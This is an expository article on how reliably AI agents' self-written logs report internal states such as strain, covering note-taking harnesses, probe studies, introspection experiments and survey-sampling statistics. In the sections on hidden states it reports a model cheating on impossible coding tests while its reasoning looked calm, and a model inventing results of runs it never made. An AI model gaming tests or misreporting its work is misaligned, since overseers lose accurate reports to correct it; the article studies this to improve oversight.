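# The Reliability of AI Agents' Logs of Their Own Internal States

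## Agents that write logs about their own states

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and work through a task with many steps without a person guiding each one. Some agents work for hours or days, and many of them write notes as they go. The notes are mostly about the task, but they can also describe the agent itself, for example by recording that it is stuck or no longer trusts an earlier decision. An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for the agent's work, may want to use these remarks as monitoring data, much as a doctor uses a patient's symptom diary, but the agent usually decides what to record.

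### Why agents keep notes

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, divide an agent into the language model and a "harness", the ordinary code around it. The harness builds the prompt, passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser, returns the results and starts the next round. A long-running agent is this loop kept going. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents, each agent ran as a continuous service with an owner, its own virtual machine, permanent storage and an email account. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, used a timer instead. It woke each of thirteen agents about every twenty minutes to take part in a social network for AI agents, which came to roughly 400 sessions per agent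 in a week.

A language model works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, which is too small to hold a week of work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that when the window resets, the current state of the task (open files, hypotheses, unfinished plans) is lost unless something has recorded it elsewhere. Agents therefore keep notes mainly for their own later use. An overseer who reads those notes for signs of trouble is using them for a second purpose, which the designers may not have considered.

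Only some agents write their own notes. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that in Cline and Gemini CLI the model writes lasting instructions for itself, while Aider relies on a user-written file and SWE-agent carries nothing over between tasks. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, any developer can let the model Claude create, update and delete files that persist between sessions.

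OpenClaw, a program for running persistent agents that appeared in November 2025, lets agents decide much of what they record. Each new agent receives a default file of working instructions, and Wilson and colleagues reprint the version they used in spring 2026. That version provides for dated daily notes and a long-term memory file, and its central instruction is "Capture what matters. Decisions, context, things to remember." It lists significant events, thoughts, decisions, opinions and lessons learned as material for the long-term file. The memory instructions do not define what matters or call for a note when the agent is stuck, strained or unsure. Elsewhere, the file includes an instruction to ask before doing anything the agent is uncertain about, but no instruction to record the uncertainty.

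OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* has since been reworded. It now says "Capture decisions, context, and things to remember", and it lists events, decisions, lessons and durable facts for long-term memory. It no longer includes "thoughts" and "opinions", which were probably the closest it came to prompting entries about the agent's own condition. The agent must still document its mistakes, but it can do that without describing its condition at the time. An agent could follow these instructions perfectly through a week of repeated failure and never write about strain. In *AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools*, Reed, Sugimura and Zangari (2025) gave coding agents a journal with even more open-ended advice, "Write entries when you feel like it".

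### Three records of the same work

An agent's self-log is the set of notes it writes about its own states. These notes are usually scattered among notes about the task rather than kept in a separate file. Two other records of the same period often exist, and they differ from the self-log mainly in who or what decides whether to write an entry.

The execution log is the surrounding software's record of the agent's actions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such logs as the product of instrumentation, which is code wrapped around the model and its tools that writes an entry whenever something passes through it. Entries can include each tool call's inputs and results, the time and the cost. OpenClaw keeps such a transcript for every session. Its central process controls the file and only adds to the end. The process records a failed command whether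 or not the agent would have mentioned it.

The model's written reasoning is the text it produces before acting, in which it weighs options or explains a change of plan. Wang and colleagues include this in the information that an execution log may hold, if the agent exposes it. The model writes both its reasoning and its self-log, and a phrase such as "this still isn't working" could appear in either. But the model produces reasoning as part of the work, and the software can save all of it, while a self-log entry exists only if the agent stopped to write one. An overseer with access to the reasoning may therefore find a remark about the agent's difficulties that is missing from the self-log.

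### Two kinds of internal state

An internal state is a condition of the agent while it works, such as strain, confidence, focus or its estimate of its own progress. The term leaves open whether the agent feels anything. Judging a log depends on how someone could find out that an entry is wrong, and internal states fall into two groups on this basis.

An overseer can check some log entries against the environment. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tests agents that act in a scene they see from a first-person view. In each round, the agent reports which of the task's requirements it has met so far, what its last step changed and whether it expects to succeed, and gives a confidence score for each judgement. An overseer can compare the first two reports with the current scene. A coding agent's claim to have read every configuration file is as easy to check, because the execution log lists the files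 it opened.

Log entries about strain are harder to test. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) studies distress-like output from language models and defines frustration by its causes (blocked goals, repeated failures) and its expression (exasperation, talk of being stuck). An observer can see both, but not whatever connects them inside the model. Systems that infer strain from behaviour have the same limitation. *Springdrift* (2026) describes software that computes a strain reading in every cycle from twelve signals, including failed tool calls, repeated attempts with the same tool and runs of consecutive failures. Its documentation acknowledges that the reading stays normal if the agent is under internal pressure but makes no errors. To test an entry about strain in that case, a researcher would have to examine the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to each word.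 One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a state from the activations. Even then, researchers could dispute whether the probe had detected strain.

Confidence looks like a borderline case because task outcomes can show whether an agent's stated confidence predicts success, but not whether the agent reported the confidence it had. If an agent gives 90 per cent confidence on each of a hundred tasks and completes fifty, its forecasts are clearly poor, even without an examination of the model's internals. But an agent could be internally doubtful and write 90 per cent out of habit, and on easy tasks its record would look excellent. As a report on an internal state, confidence therefore belongs in the same category as strain.

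Most studies of agents' self-reports concern progress and outcomes, because researchers can score those reports. But an agent can report its progress correctly without any access to its own workings. *EmbodiedMonitor* gives each agent its past actions and earlier self-assessments along with the current view, so a correct answer may show only that the agent reads its history well, as an outsider with the same history could. An agent reporting strain has no such record to consult. However, its training data contains a great deal of human writing in which people who fail repeatedly tend to say that they are frustrated. A log entry that says the same might reflect a state of the model, or the model might only be reproducing that pattern. An agent's accuracy about files and tests does not show which explanation is correct.

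Evidence about omission may carry over somewhat better. If agents leave failed tests out of their notes, they could plausibly leave out strain too, since they decide what is worth writing in both cases. This is still an inference from how agents report the state of their work to how they report their own internal states.

### From the state to the overseer

Suppose an agent spends a night trying to fix a program, and by the fortieth failed attempt it is in a state that could fairly be called strain. Several things have to happen before anyone responsible for the agent learns of it.

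For an agent to log a state, the state has to occur, and something about it must reach the process that generates the agent's words. People can be tense for an hour without noticing, and a model may likewise carry a state in its activations that has no influence on what it writes about itself. The agent then either records the state or carries on working. If it records the state, the log's format can influence the words it uses. *private-journal-mcp v2.0.0* (Claude, 2026) recounts how the developer of a journal tool renamed its "feelings" field "reflections" after an agent answered that the old label was too narrow for most of its entries.

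After an agent writes an entry, the entry may still be dropped or shortened. OpenClaw has its agents review recent daily notes every few days, copy what is durable into the long-term files and remove outdated entries from those files. A remark about a bad night that ended well could easily be left out. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gets its general lessons back in full after each reset but only a one-line summary of each entry about a past event. Software can reduce this loss by keeping the originals. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), the agent decides how to summarise, group and revise its notes while the system preserves the source evidence, although the system's checks cannot guarantee that the agent's version is complete or correct.

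Finally, someone has to read the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) notes that after a coding task, the reader commonly sees only a closing summary that the agent wrote about itself.

Modest losses compound along such a chain. If four in five states survived each of the five steps after the first, about a third would reach the overseer (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If the losses were even, that third would resemble the rest, which would be tolerable for many purposes. Uneven losses are the serious problem, such as when strain is lost more often than satisfaction, or resolved crises more often than unresolved ones. An agent can also write that it is frustrated when no corresponding state occurred.

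### When an entry gets made

Psychologists have dealt with the third step, the choice to record, for decades. In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, they ask people about their present state at many moments in daily life to avoid relying on memory. In *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022) count more than 1,700 publications using such methods and distinguish three ways of choosing the moments.

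Under the random scheme, a device signals at times the participant cannot predict. Every moment has the same chance of selection, so the share of signals at which a person is anxious estimates the share of time the person spends anxious. Stone and colleagues note that this advantage is lost unless participants answer nearly all the signals. Random signals also often miss rare, short events. Stone and colleagues give the example of an argument with a spouse during a week-long study with five signals a day. If the argument lasts twenty minutes and the 35 signals are spread randomly over 112 waking hours, the chance that any of them coincides with it is about one in ten.

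Signals at fixed intervals are simpler to run, but they can reach the agent at the same point in its routine every time. OpenClaw has offered a "heartbeat", a message that by default prompts the agent every thirty minutes to check things like email and calendars. An overseer could easily add a question about the agent's state. But if each heartbeat also started a new round of work, the agent would always get the question before anything in that round had gone wrong.

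In the event-contingent scheme, the participant makes an entry whenever a chosen event occurs, such as an argument or a cigarette, instead of waiting for a signal. This catches rare events that random signals miss, but it relies on the participant to notice the event and bother to write it down. The researcher does define beforehand what counts as an event, and a second person could often confirm that an argument happened or a cigarette was smoked.

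A volunteered entry, one the agent chooses to make, is a weaker form of this third scheme. The notes file in *Is this machine playing?* has a rule that entries come after something has happened, but it doesn't define what counts as something. "Capture what matters" is no more definite. The agent therefore has to decide what kind of event deserves an entry, whether one has occurred, and whether to write it down. If the log shows no strain for a whole day, an overseer cannot tell whether there was none, whether the agent failed to notice it, or whether the agent noticed it and thought it not worth recording.

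A prompted entry is one that an agent writes in response to a request, at a moment it did not choose. Existing software sometimes comes close to this by accident. When an agent's context window is nearly full, OpenClaw can send it a silent instruction to write its memories to disk before older material is compressed. The agent still decides what to write, so it need not mention strain. The exchange also stays out of the main transcript, so the execution log does not show how the notes came about.

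### What an overseer might want from the log

How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to learn. The least demanding use of a log is to notice a single problem. For example, the agent writes that it has been repeating the same steps without progress since midnight, and someone steps in. One true entry is enough for that, whatever else the log leaves out, but an overseer who relies only on such entries will miss every problem the agent doesn't report.

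Estimating how common a state is requires much more. Three entries about strain in a week might reflect three strained moments or three hundred, and the log alone is not enough to tell which.

Trends in how often an agent logs its bad moments are reliable only if the agent leaves out a steady share of them, and that share can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's state. When OpenClaw dropped "thoughts" and "opinions" from its list of things to save, entries about the agent's own condition may well have become rarer on every machine that used the new file. If so, an overseer charting those entries would have seen an apparent drop in strain, even though the agents were working exactly as before.

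## Whether an entry matches the state it names

An agent that writes entries only when prompted doesn't choose which moments to log, but its answers, such as a strain rating of 3 out of 7, can still be wrong. Checking an answer requires a second measurement of the same state that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. Some researchers have read the state from the model's activations. Others have held the agent's situation constant and checked whether its answers still changed, or have made a change inside the model and checked whether the model reported it.

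### How a probe reads a state

Training a probe requires examples of the model in two opposite conditions. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. They averaged the activations over the responses and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. After some rescaling, this gives a direction *v*, a list with one number for each activation at a chosen layer of the network. For a new token (a word or part of a word) with activations *h*, the probe score is the dot product *h · v*, which multiplies each activation by the matching number in *v* and adds up the results. A higher score means the activations are more like those from the happy responses.

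In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each result.

A direction that separates its own training examples may have picked up something incidental, such as exclamation marks, so it needs testing on other text. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes between versions of the message. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose became dangerous. Martorell and Bianchi told their models, for example, to respond in the happiest way possible, then deleted the instruction and scored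 the response. Across 32 pairings of a model with a state, the score was always higher when the instruction had called for more of the state, and the difference was statistically significant in 31.

Steering tests whether the model uses the direction by adding *v*, multiplied by some strength, to the activations while the model is writing and checking whether the output changes. Martorell and Bianchi showed another model pairs of responses steered in opposite directions, and it picked the intended one 63 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model and state. Steering can show that a direction influences what the model writes, but not that the direction represents only the named state or that the model uses it the same way without steering.

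### Ratings that moved the wrong way

Martorell and Bianchi used these probes to check self-ratings in eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters: three LLaMA models, four Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user, on topics from everyday tasks to situations meant to bring out a particular state. After every response, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was at that moment. They asked in a copy of the conversation that they then discarded, so the question didn't affect later turns. They read each probe twice, once averaged over the response the model had just written and once at the point where it began answering the rating question.

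Over the ten turns, the average rating rose for all four states, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. The probe scores rose only for impulsivity, and those for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. An overseer who saw only the ratings would have recorded the models as becoming happier and more focused, although the probe scores suggested the opposite.

Opposite trends could still hide agreement from one turn to the next, so the researchers also fitted a regression that allows for the drift. In 13 of the 32 pairings, higher ratings went with higher probe scores taken before the question, but in those pairings the probe explained an average of only 2.0 per cent of the variance in the ratings. When the probe was read after the question, the count rose to 19 pairings and the average to 13.6 per cent. Both averages leave out the pairings with no reliable positive link, so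 they overstate the agreement across all 32.

Steering along a state's direction did, however, move the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 pairings, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. The ratings evidently depended on the models' activations along these directions.

The models' ratings did not draw on information specific to the state being rated. A rating was most strongly linked to its own state's probe in only 9 of 32 pairings, when picking one of the four probes at random would give about 8. On a finer measure, the ratings favoured their own probes slightly more than chance. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the wellbeing probe. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of the user almost as much as their ratings of "the assistant". If agents' notes work the same way, an entry about lost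 focus might correctly signal that something is wrong without showing that focus is the problem.

The link between the rating and the earlier state was no stronger in larger models, in either the LLaMA or the Gemma family, though larger models did distinguish themselves from the user more clearly. The largest model in the study is small compared with the frontier models that companies use as agents.

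### What the question changes

The difference between 2.0 and 13.6 per cent suggests that the question itself matters. To isolate its effect, Martorell and Bianchi compared the start of the answer with the start of the model's next ordinary response, so that only the preceding user message differed. The rating question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, enough to move a typical score to the edge of its normal range. A question about the length of the previous response produced a shift of the same size, so asking about feelings did not cause the shift.

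The nature of the shift is less clear. In models of this kind, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a question asked after a response can change only what the model computes next, not the activations behind the response. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings taken just before a response strongly predict its emotional tone, with a correlation of 0.87. Much of the 3.1 may therefore come from the model preparing to write a single digit instead of a conversational reply. That would be a milder effect than "disturbing" a state, but it would not show that the rating describes the earlier state. The model could in principle use its earlier activations when answering, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does.

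Asking people about an emotion can change it. Martorell and Bianchi cite Karim Kassam and Wendy Berry Mendes, who reported in 2013 that people's physical reactions to emotional situations depend on whether someone is asking about their emotions. They also cite Matthew Lieberman and colleagues, who found in 2007 that putting feelings into words disrupts the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. A researcher cannot undo that effect in a person. With a model, the researcher can keep the question from affecting the rest of the work by discarding the copy that contains it, but the answer still comes from a model that has just read the question.

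An agent that volunteers an entry still has to stop working and start writing about itself. Martorell and Bianchi did not test that switch, but in their study a question about response length shifted the probe readings as much as one about happiness, so turning to a notes file might well shift them too. Their models also had to answer with a single digit and no prior reasoning, whereas an agent writing a note can first review its failed attempts. That review could produce a better account of its work, though perhaps only one that a colleague could write from the same history.

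### A tool that only promised relief

A researcher without access to activations can still keep an agent's situation fixed and change only the words around it. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, did this with four frontier models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). Each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason each time. Szeider did not tell the models that the task was impossible. Every tool call had to include a few words on the model's current state and a rating from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

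In half of the 80 main runs, the model also had a tool called reset_state. According to its description, the tool was recommended for moments of "elevated processing strain" and would restore a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other runs, the model instead had a tool that checked the system's status and reported that everything was working normally.

On the call after a "reset", the distress rating was 1.17 points lower on average, though the task was as hopeless as before. Szeider then ran versions that kept the soothing language only in the tool's description or only in its reply.

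| Model | Both soothing | Description only | Reply only | Status check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

*Average change in the distress rating from the call that used the tool to the next call.*

The description alone produced the whole effect in most models. GPT-5.1's distress ratings changed least, but they started low, at about 2 out of 7, so they had little room to fall.

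The models chose when to use the reset tool. If they used it when their ratings were unusually high, the next rating would probably have been lower anyway. Szeider answers that the models also chose when to check the status, and that their ratings fell less afterwards. This only partly answers the objection, because the reset tool's description invited use at moments of strain and the status tool's did not. The ratings over whole sessions are better evidence, since they do not depend on when a model used the tool. Between the first ten calls and the calls after the fortieth, Grok 4's average rating rose by 2.78 points with the status tool and by 1.26 with the reset tool. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the difference was small for Gemini.

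Szeider also told the models that words like "strain" and "baseline" in the tools were cosmetic, and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset, so obedience to the tool's description doesn't fully explain the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

The models' own words changed less than their numerical ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic" in one case, but across all the resets the balance of positive, negative and neutral labels did not change significantly. Self-logs consist mostly of words, so the 1.17-point drop may overstate how much a soothing tool would change a self-log.

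Szeider raises the serious possibility that the lower rating is accurate. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may be describing a real change, because expecting relief can reduce pain. A description that promises relief might likewise change the model's processing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, lends this some support. Emotion probes gave more positive readings when Anthropic's researchers introduced their questions to the model as an interview by the company's model welfare team than when they asked the same questions alone. Wording can evidently change activations as well as ratings. However, that test involved a different model and a different kind of wording, and Anthropic warns that probes also react to the surface tone of a text.

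Whether the difference between these readings matters to an overseer depends on how they use the log. An overseer who wants to know the agent's condition would value an accurate report, even if a few soothing words had produced the state it describes. But if they use reported strain to spot tasks that are making no progress, they would be misled under either reading.

### Detecting planted changes

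Ratings this easy to move raise the question of whether models have any access to their own states. The clearest evidence that they do comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's internal state themselves and so know what a correct report would be. Jack Lindsey found that models can sometimes report a concept that a researcher has added to their activations. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten labelled words. In some trials they added a concept's direction to the activations at one of the words, and in others they changed nothing. The text was the same either way, and the model had to name the affected position or answer "none".

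Qwen3-4B named the right position in 54 per cent of the planted trials, LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44 per cent and Gemma-3-12B in 66 per cent, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. When the researchers had planted nothing, the models still named a position in 11, 37 and 12 per cent of trials respectively. With shuffled digits as labels, LLaMA raised a false alarm 87 per cent of the time.

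These conditions were favourable, because Zou and colleagues tuned the strength and location of the planted change for each model and kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Even so, the false alarms would be a problem for a log. Suppose an agent is strained at 5 per cent of moments and detects this as well as Gemma located planted concepts. It would correctly report strain at 3.3 per cent of all moments (0.05 × 0.66) and wrongly report it at 11.4 per cent (0.95 × 0.12), so fewer than a quarter of its reports of strain would be true.

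The experiments also showed how a model can hold information about a change without reporting it. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one token to another. A group of heads in the middle layers, which Zou and colleagues call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried the position. A self-log could similarly be blank even though the model holds information about the state.

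Critics dispute how much of this counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues, whom Zou and colleagues cite, argue that the models may only be detecting that something is abnormal. Hahami and colleagues found that when models are asked only whether anything changed, part of their apparent success comes from a general push towards answering "yes". Asking a model to choose among ten positions avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether the model could tell strain from boredom, because a model can name the affected word without identifying the concept planted there.

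Strain in an agent would also arise from the work, without anyone planting it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this. They gave Llama-3 70B, Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3-4B questions with two competing answers, such as the capital of France after a claim that it is New York, and measured how strongly each answer was present in the activations as the model reasoned. After seeing some examples with their scores, the models could often predict the strength of their own internal "beliefs" well above chance. But they needed those examples to learn what the scores meant, and an agent writing about strain has no scored examples of its own.

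### States that leave no trace in the text

A state can also affect an agent's work without appearing in anything it writes. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as summing a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. In one run, the "desperate" score was low on the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the shortcut worked.

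Steering showed that the "desperate" direction contributed to the cheating. The model cheated more when the researchers strengthened it, and also when they weakened "calm". With less "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capital letters, but with more "desperate" it cheated just as much while its reasoning sometimes read as "composed and methodical", with no sign of emotion.

An overseer reading that agent's notes would find no mention of desperation, and in those cases the written reasoning wouldn't reveal it either. This may happen less often without steering. Adding a direction artificially might skip whatever usually leads a model to express the state. If so, ordinary desperation would show in the text more often than the steered kind did. Anthropic proposes watching the activations during use, as an early warning that doesn't depend on the model mentioning its state.

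Later models have shown related mismatches. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into short written explanations. In a coding session where it could not run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The tool's explanation at that point was that the model had never run anything and was inventing the result. In other conversations, the model gave introspective answers that, according to the tool, it was treating as a scripted performance. Anthropic does not regard these cases as signs of serious misalignment.

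The confidence an agent expresses can also differ from its actual confidence. In July, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure.

### Probes as a standard

The closest frontier-model equivalent of Martorell and Bianchi's comparison is in Anthropic's June card. In automated interviews, Claude Mythos 5 rated its sentiment about its circumstances on a 7-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings with 57 emotion probes. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size. The model rated its situation higher when the "refreshed" probe was more active (0.40) and lower when the "exasperated" probe was (−0.37). A correlation of 0.40 accounts for about 16 per cent of the variance (0.40²), close to the 13.6 per cent in the small models.

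The figures are not strictly comparable, since 0.40 is the best result from 57 probes. More importantly, Anthropic took its readings on the turn in which the model gave the rating. In the small models, the rating was strongly linked to the state on that turn, but its link to the state before the question nearly vanished. The June comparison therefore does not show whether a frontier model's rating describes its state before the question. The September card's contents list no section on emotion probes.

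In 99 per cent of its interview responses, Claude Mythos 5 included the caveat that it had no way to verify whether its introspection reached its underlying computation. Similar doubts appeared in at least 83 per cent of responses from each of the six Claude models that Anthropic compared. The caveat is itself a self-report, and because it appears in almost every response, it does not help distinguish accurate entries from inaccurate ones.

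When a model's rating and a probe disagree, the probe may be wrong. Researchers build probes by having a model act happy or write about frightened characters, so a probe may track the emotion in the text more than any state of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track the emotion relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's, rather than continuously tracking the assistant's own state. A probe reading taken while an agent writes "I have been frustrated all night" might therefore be high because of the sentence, regardless of the agent's state during the night. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that a reading taken after a rating question may also partly reflect the number the model is about to write. Their reading from before the question avoids this problem, and they argue that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't match even the tone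 of the model's last response, whatever else the probe picks up.

Training might make self-reports more accurate where a true answer is available. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their own processing, such as which of a layer's specialised sub-networks handled a given word, or how spread out their predictions for the next word were. The models learned to do this without losing other abilities. Software can check each of these answers against the actual computation, but there is no comparable record for strain. Geiping points out that probes for whether a state is positive or negative cannot be calibrated against an objective signal. A developer could train an agent until its strain reports agreed with a probe, but the reports would then be only as accurate as the probe.

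## How choosing what to record distorts the totals

Even if every entry in a self-log is accurate, the totals can be badly wrong, because the agent may be more likely to write an entry in some states than in others.

Suppose an agent is strained at 100 of its 1,000 steps, and writes a log entry at 30 per cent of the strained steps and 2 per cent of the others. These percentages are its recording rates, the share of steps in each state that receive an entry. The log holds 30 entries that report strain and 18 that report its absence, so 62.5 per cent of entries report strain, although the agent was strained at only 10 per cent of its steps.

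The true odds that a step is strained are 1 to 9. The agent is 15 times as likely to record a strained step as an ordinary one, so the odds in the log are 15 to 9, and 62.5 per cent of the recorded steps are strained.

### Why the other 952 steps are missing

Statisticians would treat the steps without an entry as missing data and ask why they are missing. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) set out the standard answers in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. Data are "missing completely at random" if the chance of recording a value doesn't depend on the data, as when a disk fault erases some of an agent's notes haphazardly. The remaining notes are then a smaller but fair sample.

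Data are "missing at random", a rather misleading name, if the chance of recording a value depends only on things the researcher can see. An agent might write few notes while running tests and many while planning. If it is also strained more often during tests, its notes will understate how often it is strained overall. But the execution log shows which steps were tests. As long as strain doesn't affect whether the agent writes a note within each kind of work, the overseer can estimate strain separately for tests and planning, then weight each estimate by that work's share of all steps.

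Data are "not missing at random" if the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself. The log in the example fits this definition because strain prompts the agent to write. Sorting the agent's steps by type of work would not remove the bias.

In 2006, Marlin and colleagues studied listeners to LaunchCast, a Yahoo radio service on which people could rate songs from one to five stars. The main analysis covered 5,400 listeners who had already rated songs of their own choosing and who also rated ten songs that the researchers picked at random. Figures for the same data in *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (Liu et al., 2023) imply that listeners gave four or five stars in about 40 per cent of their ratings of songs they chose, but in only about 9 per cent of their ratings of the random songs.

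The totals differed because of which songs received a rating, not because listeners misreported their tastes. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song twice, once by choice and once when it was picked at random, and Marlin and colleagues found good agreement between the two ratings. Part of the gap arose before anyone chose to rate, since listeners could steer the station towards music they liked. But nearly 65 per cent of listeners also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) describes two peaks in the self-chosen ratings, at one star and at five. An analyst with only those ratings could not have guessed how rare high opinions were among songs picked at random.

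### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from two numbers for each member of a population, which here means each of the agent's *N* steps. Let *X* be 1 if the agent was strained at that step and 0 if it was not. Let *R* be 1 if the agent recorded the step and 0 if it did not. Writing "mean" for the average over all *N* steps, the share of entries that report strain is mean(*RX*) / mean(*R*). In the example this is 0.030 / 0.048 = 0.625. The true share is mean(*X*), or 0.1. Subtracting one from the other gives

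error = [mean(*RX*) − mean(*R*) × mean(*X*)] / mean(*R*)

The top line is the covariance of *R* and *X*, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. Since *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *f* is mean(*R*), the share of steps recorded. Dividing that by *f* leaves √((1 − *f*)/*f*), so

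error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of *X*. In the example, ρ is about 0.39, the middle term is 4.45 and σ is 0.3. Their product is 0.525, the gap between 62.5 and 10 per cent.

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. An overseer can't change the difficulty, which reflects how much the state varies. If the agent were strained at every step, for example, σ would be zero and a single entry would give the right answer. The quantity term reaches zero only when the agent records every step. The remaining factor is the correlation, which measures data quality. If software chose the steps at random, the correlation would average zero and would typically be about 0.03 in size for a population of 1,000. The agent's own choices made it about twelve times as large.

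The identity requires no assumptions about probability, because it only rearranges averages. However, the overseer cannot use it to determine how wrong a particular log is. The log contains only steps the agent recorded, so the overseer cannot estimate the correlation between recording and strain from the log alone. The 48 entries prove only that the agent was strained at between 30 and 982 steps.

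Meng also warns that the identity applies only if the recorded values can be trusted. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) gives an example in which half a population is vaccinated, only vaccinated people answer a survey, and half of them read the question backwards. The survey's estimate is 50 per cent, which is correct even though the sample is badly biased. *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts* (Dempsey, 2020) extends the identity to cover inaccurate tests and shows that testing errors can enlarge, shrink or even reverse the error caused by selection. Even if an overseer somehow learned that a log's total was right, they could not conclude that its entries were accurate or fairly chosen.

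### How much 48 entries are worth

The error can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen steps that would give an equally accurate estimate on average. "Accurate" here refers to the mean squared error. Meng's formula is approximately

effective sample size = *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ²

For the agent's log this comes to 0.33, or a third of one step. To check this, we can compare the log with an overseer who looks at one random step and guesses that the whole run was like it. Nine times in ten they will guess 0 per cent and be wrong by 10 points, and otherwise they will guess 100 per cent and be wrong by 90. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 30 points, while the log is wrong by 52.5. A random sample of 48 steps would typically be wrong by about 4.

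In a large population, even a small correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer can make a sample much less accurate than its size suggests. Meng imagines pooling polls from before the 2016 US presidential election that together reached 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. If Donald Trump's supporters were one tenth of a percentage point less likely than other voters to report their preference, the correlation would be only about −0.005, but the 2.3 million answers would give an estimate only about as accurate as 400 answers from a true random sample. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 in a large election survey.

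Researchers can rarely measure such losses, because they seldom know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since US health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran one of them through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021, that survey overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high, and an Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 was 4.2 points too high. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10.

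Bradley and colleagues' figure reflects every source of error, including question wording and who responded. The Axios–Ipsos poll did better largely because Ipsos recruited its panel through postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. A small sample did not by itself make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) made a similar comparison in India and found that a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700.

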